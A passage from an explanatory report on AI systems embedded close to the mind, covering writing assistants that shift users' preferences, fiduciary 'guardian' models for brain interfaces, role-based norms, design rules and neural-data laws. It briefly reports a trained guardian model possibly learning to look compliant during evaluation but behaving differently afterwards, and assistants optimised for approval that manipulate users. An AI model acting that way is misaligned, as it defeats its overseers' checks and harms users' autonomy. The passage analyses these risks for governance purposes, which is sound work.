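2. Afterwards, the software decides at random each week whether suggestions will appear. Weeks are better than single letters, because a phrase from Monday may still be in her head on Tuesday.
3. Someone who doesn't know which letters had help scores what each one asks for and how firmly. Spelling and polish don't count.
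4. For a decision with serious consequences, such as whether to withhold rent, she drafts a letter and her reasons twice on different days, once with suggestions and once without. A coin decides the order, because people also change their minds simply by thinking again. She then reads both with the assistant off, and once more with it on.

The last step borrows Meier and D'Sa's confrontation strategy, and their redesign strategy also applies. If the tenant demands repairs when she writes alone but only hints at them when the assistant helps, the company can change how the assistant presents suggestions, for instance by offering a firm and a gentle version together, until it no longer affects what she asks for.

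One person's letters give weak evidence. Suppose the tenant makes a firm demand in 14 of 20 letters without help and in 8 of 20 with it. The difference is 30 percentage points, but with so few letters the margin of error is about 29 points. She would need many more letters to detect a smaller effect reliably.

Lasting learning is a more serious problem. Meier and D'Sa recommend cross-checks for deep brain stimulation because most of its mental effects stop soon after the current does. They consider these checks impracticable for electroconvulsive therapy and magnetic stimulation, whose effects last longer. A writing assistant may be more like those treatments. Suppose the tenant made firm demands in 70 per cent of her letters before she had the assistant, and a year later makes them in 40 per cent of letters with it and 45 per cent without it. The on/off comparison shows a gap of 5 points,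 although firm demands in her unaided letters have fallen by 25 points. The more thoroughly a user has learned to write like the assistant, the smaller the gap becomes, and a company could report a gap of zero as proof that its product has no influence.

The letters from before she started would reveal the 25 points, but not what caused them. To find the cause, a company could give the assistant to half its new customers immediately and to the rest six months later, then compare what the two groups write unaided just before the second group starts.

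Dependence distorts the comparison in the other direction. A user who has let the assistant finish her sentences for a year may write short, flat letters when it stops, and ask for less because asking takes effort. The difference would then partly reflect lost habits rather than the assistant's influence on what she wants. Her memory of the other state may also be unreliable. Van Hilten, Marinus and colleagues (2019) suggest that Parkinson's patients can underrate their brain stimulation because they no longer notice the symptoms it relieves, and they set out to study whether briefly testing the stimulation again changes patients' satisfaction. A writer may likewise forget how long a difficult letter used to take her, and dismiss a useful tool after one good morning without it.

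The comparison also can't show that the unassisted answer is the right one. Meier and D'Sa accept that a patient's authentic preference may be the one they express with the current on, and a shy tenant may say what she means only when something helps her to begin. Switching off the tenant's assistant also leaves other influences in place. She still has her spelling checker and last year's letters to copy from, and her landlord may still be using an assistant to write to her.

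## Duties, design rules and laws for systems close to the mind

Asking a user the same question with a device on and off can show that the device affects the answer, but someone still has to choose which answer to act on. Clients have a related problem with lawyers, since few can tell whether the advice they get is good. The law responds by placing duties on the lawyer rather than trying to establish what each client really wants. Some researchers would treat embedded systems in much the same way.

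### A device with a lawyer's duties

A *fiduciary* is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, such as a trustee, a doctor or a lawyer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would extend this status to brain foundation models, which learn general patterns from many people's brain recordings so that developers can adapt them to tasks such as decoding speech or steering a robotic arm. Their main reason is that users can't check how such a model interprets their brain signals. The law professor Jack Balkin had already argued that online platforms should owe their users fiduciary duties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would build the duties into the software as well as the law.

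- *Loyalty* means putting neither the maker's profit nor anyone else's interests above the user's, and disclosing whatever might get in the way of this.
- *Care* means thorough design, testing and monitoring, and active support for the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- *Confidentiality* means exposing as little revealing brain data as possible, and sharing it only on terms the user has agreed to.

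The software's main model would decode the brain signals and propose an action. A second program, the *guardian model*, would check each proposed action or data transfer against written fiduciary rules, and block or redirect anything that breaks them. For example, if an advertiser asked for a user's recordings, the guardian should refuse.

Ethicists, doctors and lawyers would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases. It could also learn from how human professionals handle confidential information. Testers would then try to trick it, and independent reviewers would audit it throughout its working life. They would check, among other things, whether the decoder was making up its user's intentions. As electrodes wear out, a model can fill in the missing signals with guesses, which keeps the device working but may eventually produce actions the user never intended.

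The paper is a proposal and reports no tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on ratings may learn to look compliant during an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. In the closest experiment, Williams and colleagues had one model filter a booking assistant's training data. One harmful behaviour stopped, but another replaced it. A guardian that judged one action at a time would also miss harm that builds up slowly. Each of the apologetic phrases that made the tenant meek would pass its check, so it would also need to compare her letters over months.

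### Signals that come before a decision

The brain starts to prepare a movement before the person is aware of intending it. A robotic arm that used this early activity could respond faster, but it might also move before its user had decided to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose letting such preconscious signals assist an action but never start it.

Suppose the arm normally moves when the decoder estimates at least a 90 per cent probability that the user is commanding a reach. When preparatory activity appears, the system could lower this threshold to 75 per cent for the next second. The arm would then respond sooner to a command, but would stay still if none came.

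The rule is meaningless without a limit on how far preparatory activity can lower the requirement. If it could fall to 10 per cent, ordinary noise in the signal would often be enough to move the arm, and the early activity would effectively have started the movement. It is also hard to verify that a system follows the rule, because no electrode records awareness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking regularly whether the early signals match what the user then consciously does, and recalibrating if they don't. That would catch bad predictions, but a system could predict every reach correctly and still start some too soon.

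The rule suits arms and cursors, which act only on command. An adaptive stimulator changes its current without one, so the patient's control has to come from agreeing in advance to limits on how the current may vary.

### Whether loyalty requires knowing someone's interests

One objection to fiduciary AI is that serving a person's interests requires knowing what they are, and an embedded system helps form the wishes that would normally indicate those interests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves call it a practical challenge to define and measure a user's best interest without restricting the user's autonomy.

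The objection has little force against the duty of loyalty. A trustee who secretly buys the trust's house for himself breaks that duty even if nobody knows what the beneficiary would have done with the house. Similarly, the assistant's makers would be disloyal to the tenant if a landlords' association paid them to have it suggest gentler letters, however firm her letters ought to be. Confidentiality doesn't depend on a theory of her interests either, because she can say who may see her letters.

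But the tenant's meekness came from an assistant tuned to offer phrases she would accept, and no landlord paid for it. One could call this a conflict of interest if the company earns more when she accepts more phrases. However, a charity that tuned its free assistant the same way, sincerely believing that the phrases she accepted helped her, would have the same effect on her without being disloyal.

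The objection does succeed against the duty of care, which doesn't settle whether Ruth's memory aid should put her comfort tonight ahead of her memories next year. Human fiduciaries manage without a rule for such choices because their clients can usually instruct them, and because a lawyer who handles a house sale rarely changes what the client wants from a house. A stimulator, however, can change both its user's interests and the instructions it receives.

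Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose two ways to keep the duty of care from becoming paternalism. The system could warn the user or suggest a less intrusive option and then obey, an approach taken from Cass Sunstein. Or it could pause when it detects confusion or pressure, explain the choice, and continue once the user understands. Both leave the decision to the user as they are at that moment. That is sensible for someone rushed into sharing brain data, but the manic Parkinson's patient would have dismissed a warning, and the tenant shows no sign of confusion. Fiduciary duties therefore help more with excluding other people's interests than with identifying the user's own.

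### What a prosthesis, a secretary and a therapist may do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning a system that serves one person in a particular role with the norms appropriate to that role. The system should treat the person's preferences as information about how to do the job well.

When developers train chatbots, raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally like to receive it. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, so it is misleading to say that training aligns the model with anyone's preferences. A single score can work for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people know roughly how to weigh price against quality. It is unlikely to work across a person's whole life, because what someone wants in one setting is a poor guide to what they want in another. For example, someone who likes brisk emails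 at work may not want to sound brisk to her brother.

For general-purpose assistants, the paper suggests the ideal of a good assistant, which stays uncertain about what its user wants. When a choice is hard because the options can't easily be compared, it helps the user understand them without claiming to know which is best. It lets the user's values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people, which may mean refusing to harm them.

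More specific roles permit different amounts of influence. Suppose the tenant dictates, "I suppose I could wait another month for the heating."

| Role | What it does with her sentence | Influence it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthesis | Says the sentence, after correcting any sounds it misread | As little as possible | Improving her wording, or refusing to speak because it disapproves |
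| Secretary | Writes it down, mentions that she has already waited two months, and asks whether to send it | Reminders, drafts and an occasional objection | Deciding how firm she should be |
| Therapist | Asks why she finds it hard to insist, and may work on this with her for weeks | Deliberate change, on a problem she has brought | Choosing the aim for her, or keeping her dependent |

Roles handle changing preferences better than most of the formal objectives. A secretary can see that the tenant should decide whether to send the letter without knowing whether the tenant's preferences in January or in June have more authority. A therapist is allowed to try to change what the tenant wants, which Carroll and colleagues' constraint on real-time reward would forbid.

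They also show that one set of norms can't fit every device. A good assistant might refuse to write a cruel message, but a speech prosthesis that refused to say one would silence a man who has no other fluent way to speak. People who speak without a prosthesis face no such restriction. He may still face consequences for what he says, as anyone would.

A company could exploit this flexibility by calling its writing assistant a coach and claiming a coach's freedom to influence users. The user should therefore choose the role, and the software should start with the most restrained role that is adequate for the task. It should switch from secretary to therapist only when the user explicitly asks, not because a letter contains a sad sentence.

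Some embedded systems have no obvious human counterpart. A memory aid keeps records like a diary, but it can also interrupt its user. A husband might remind his wife of a promise, but he has his own stake in their life together. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* leaves the norms for assistants to collective decision, which is reasonable, but existing norms can be bad, and the paper accepts that many social norms are oppressive. Even if secretaries had traditionally softened their employers' letters, that would be no reason for software to do so.

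The training also doesn't match the target. In the paper's account, developers would teach these norms through human judgements of good assistance, but someone rating a single reply can't see that the same tenant has become steadily more apologetic over a year.

### Design rules and the evidence for them

Engineers could adopt some narrower rules without settling on a target. The simplest is to require confirmation before a system speaks, sends or acts. The man who used his speech prosthesis at home corrected thousands of sentences, so users can catch many misreadings. But he left twice as many imperfect sentences uncorrected. Confirmation seems to protect users much less against influence. In the autocomplete experiments, no suggestion entered the text until the writer pressed a key, but writers' opinions still shifted.

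A second possibility is to offer several suggestions that differ in substance. Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives, which should help if biased scanning causes the shift in opinion, but no study seems to have measured the effect. Researchers could do so by repeating the experiment on the death penalty and fracking with an extra group that sees a phrase for each side. The rule would also need a test for whether suggestions differ enough, since otherwise "I would be grateful" and "I would be most grateful" could count as alternatives.

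Evidence is also lacking that marking the words a system supplied would help. General warnings failed in the autocomplete study, but marks would show the writer which sentences to reconsider. They would probably do little, though, if writers' attitudes shift through biased scanning rather than self-perception.

Limits on optimising for approval have a stronger theoretical basis. A system can't raise its score by changing the user if the score excludes the user's later approval. Experiments by Williams and colleagues mostly show which limits are too weak, including short conversations and added safety data. A stricter limit would let approval determine how long suggestions are and when they appear, but not what they argue for. This limit is untested and might be hard to enforce, because a suggestion that appears only when the writer is tired may have more influence than the same words in the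 morning.

Users could also set limits on influence themselves. Stimulators already enforce a technical limit, since they can't exceed the maximum current a clinician has programmed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest adjustable data settings that would let someone allow health research but forbid marketing. The tenant could similarly turn off suggestions in any sentence that makes a demand. Gamblers who lock their own accounts show that some people will use a limit they can set in advance. But there is no comparable evidence that people can foresee which influences they will need to limit, and those who never notice an influence have no reason to limit it.

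Regular periods without assistance might preserve a user's own habits, but the evidence for this is only modest. In the experiment with an invented disease, people kept making the AI's errors immediately after its advice stopped, so a short break may not undo what someone has learned. Nobody has shown how long a break would have to be. A break from an implant may be dangerous, as it was for the man with OCD who relapsed within a day of switching his off.

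The last rule is that the makers of an implant should guarantee continued support or safe removal. The woman who lost her epilepsy implant when its manufacturer failed shows why a company's promise isn't enough. To keep money and spare parts available, a manufacturer could pay into a fund that its creditors can't touch and leave its technical documents with a hospital so that another firm could maintain the device. We found no evidence on which arrangement works best. But the case for this rule, unlike the case for marking text, doesn't depend on an uncertain claim about psychology.

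### Laws on data and laws on influence

A law can restrict what a company learns about someone's mind or what it does to that mind. Recent legislation mostly restricts what companies learn. According to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*, Colorado passed the first US law on neural data in 2024. California followed that year, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026, before Delaware became the sixth state with such a law.

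| Law or instrument | Mainly concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-data laws in Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana | Data | In force |
| Delaware, HB 380 | Data | Signed in September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Vermont, S.71 | Data | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2028 |
| Vermont, H.814 | Both, but only as a statement of rights | Enacted without enforceable duties |
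| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Influence | In force since February 2025 |
| Chile's constitution | Both | In force since 2021 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Both | Adopted in November 2025, not binding |

Vermont's S.71, for example, is a data law that requires a company to get clear consent before processing neural data, according to the law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). The company may use the data only where reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it was collected. The law applies to any company that handles the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers in a year, regardless of its revenue. It exempts health information that federal law already protects, so it will not cover some medical devices.

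Cooley raises the open question of whether using customers' brain data to improve a focus-training app's own AI model is necessary to the service. There is a credible argument that it is, but the law doesn't address the question. This matters for embedded systems because retraining on users' data is one way the feedback loop closes. Even if the law permits retraining, it doesn't distinguish between a model that has learned to read people better and one that has learned to make them easier to please.

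Delaware's law is broader. *Delaware Expands Privacy Law with New Third-Party Due Diligence Requirements* (Hamraie, Eissa and Hsia, 2026) reports that sensitive data will include neural data and inferences that reveal sensitive characteristics. The law might therefore cover a writing assistant that inferred a user's illness from her letters, even if it had no access to her brain signals. But these laws still regulate information. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such laws, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data, not to regulate the AI that might use it.

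As introduced, Vermont Legislature's *H.814* (2026) would have prohibited electronic devices from bypassing people's conscious decision-making without their consent. Legislators removed this and the other enforceable parts. The remaining text recognises rights to mental privacy, to freedom of thought and to change one's decision about neurotechnology, but it imposes no obligations on companies. A state advisory council must report by 15 January 2027 on what protections should follow.

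Even the original wording would have been hard to apply in some cases. A stimulator changes the current without its user consciously deciding on each change, though the user may have consented to that. The tenant consciously accepted every phrase, so a court might well find that her assistant had not bypassed anything.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include some forms of influence. But it has to argue case by case and can't directly regulate medical devices. The proposed MIND Act would direct the Commission to study how the law should protect neural data. In May 2026, Modern Action's *MIND Act of 2025* listed the bill as still in committee, with no vote scheduled.

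The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest binding rule on influence. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The explanatory text says that machine-brain interfaces could make such techniques easier to use, because they allow more control over what stimuli a person receives. It also says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, for instance with the patient's explicit consent.

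The ban sets a minimum standard but doesn't specify whose wishes a system should serve. It also relies on ideas that have already caused problems for alignment targets. A lawyer needs something like Carroll and colleagues' inaction baseline to show that someone would have decided otherwise, and an account of the person's interests to show significant harm. The tenant's case would probably fail on several points, since nobody set out to manipulate her and a court might not count a few more weeks without heating as significant harm. The case would be much stronger against a brain interface that steered its wearer into ruinous purchases.

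Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information derived from it. This protection could cover influence on brain activity, but the best-known ruling so far concerns data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain recordings it had kept from a headset used by Guido Girardi, a former senator.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology covers both subjects. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that the Recommendation warns about products that can influence behaviour or foster dependency, and calls for clearer oversight. It also covers a device's whole life, from design to disposal, which matters to patients whose implants outlast the manufacturer. But it isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on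 neurotechnology ethics* points out.

European advisers now want binding policy to move in the same direction. In *Governing neuro-AI*, published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism in September 2026, the European Commission's independent ethics group argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim for systems that can infer mental states and shape thinking through continuous feedback. It adds that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed and that rules should be proportionate to what the technology can do.

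Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a model amendment that would extend a data law to regulate influence. It would forbid any business that processes neural data from using them against the consumer's best interests, and would require continuous monitoring of AI that acts on those data. These duties go well beyond consent and necessity, but they would not cover the tenant's assistant, because it processes text rather than neural data.

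### Whether the mind needs new rights

Campaigners for *neurorights* want the law to recognise rights that specifically protect the brain and mind. Two of the rights they usually propose directly concern influence. *Cognitive liberty* is the freedom to make decisions about one's own mind, including whether to use technology that changes it. *Mental integrity* is protection against others altering one's mind harmfully or without permission. The ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed versions of both in 2017, along with rights to mental privacy and psychological continuity.

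Supporters argue that older laws didn't anticipate devices that read and stimulate the brain, and that naming a right gives courts and legislators a basis for rulings and further laws. The Chilean case gives them some support, since the court relied on the amendment only two years after it took effect.

The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz replied in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that the proposed rights lack adequate scholarly foundations and treat the brain as more special than it is. Human rights law already protects freedom of thought, and the European Union's charter names mental integrity. Adding poorly defined rights could weaken these existing ones. On this view, lawyers should work out what existing rights require of new devices.

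Vagueness is the more serious objection for designers. A right to mental integrity can't forbid every unrequested change of mind, because it would then forbid advertising and most conversation. If it forbids only harmful or illegitimate changes, designers still need a way to decide which changes those are. A right against having a stimulator switched to a new setting without permission is much easier to apply, because a log can record whether anyone asked.

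In a related criticism of neural-data laws, Solove's *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) accepts that neural data needs protection but argues that protecting it alone can't secure the privacy of the mind. Companies can infer a great deal about mental activity from other information, and many legal definitions of neural data don't cover the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worry instead that blanket rules may burden research on crude recordings that reveal very little.

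Both complaints are reasons to regulate what a company does rather than where its information comes from. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) recommends the same approach for brain research. For embedded systems, such a rule could forbid a company to tune any product to change what its users want unless they had asked for the change. It would apply equally to a headband that reads brain signals and an assistant that reads half a sentence. Regulators would need access to the score that each system learns to raise, because consent forms and lists of collected data would not reveal it.
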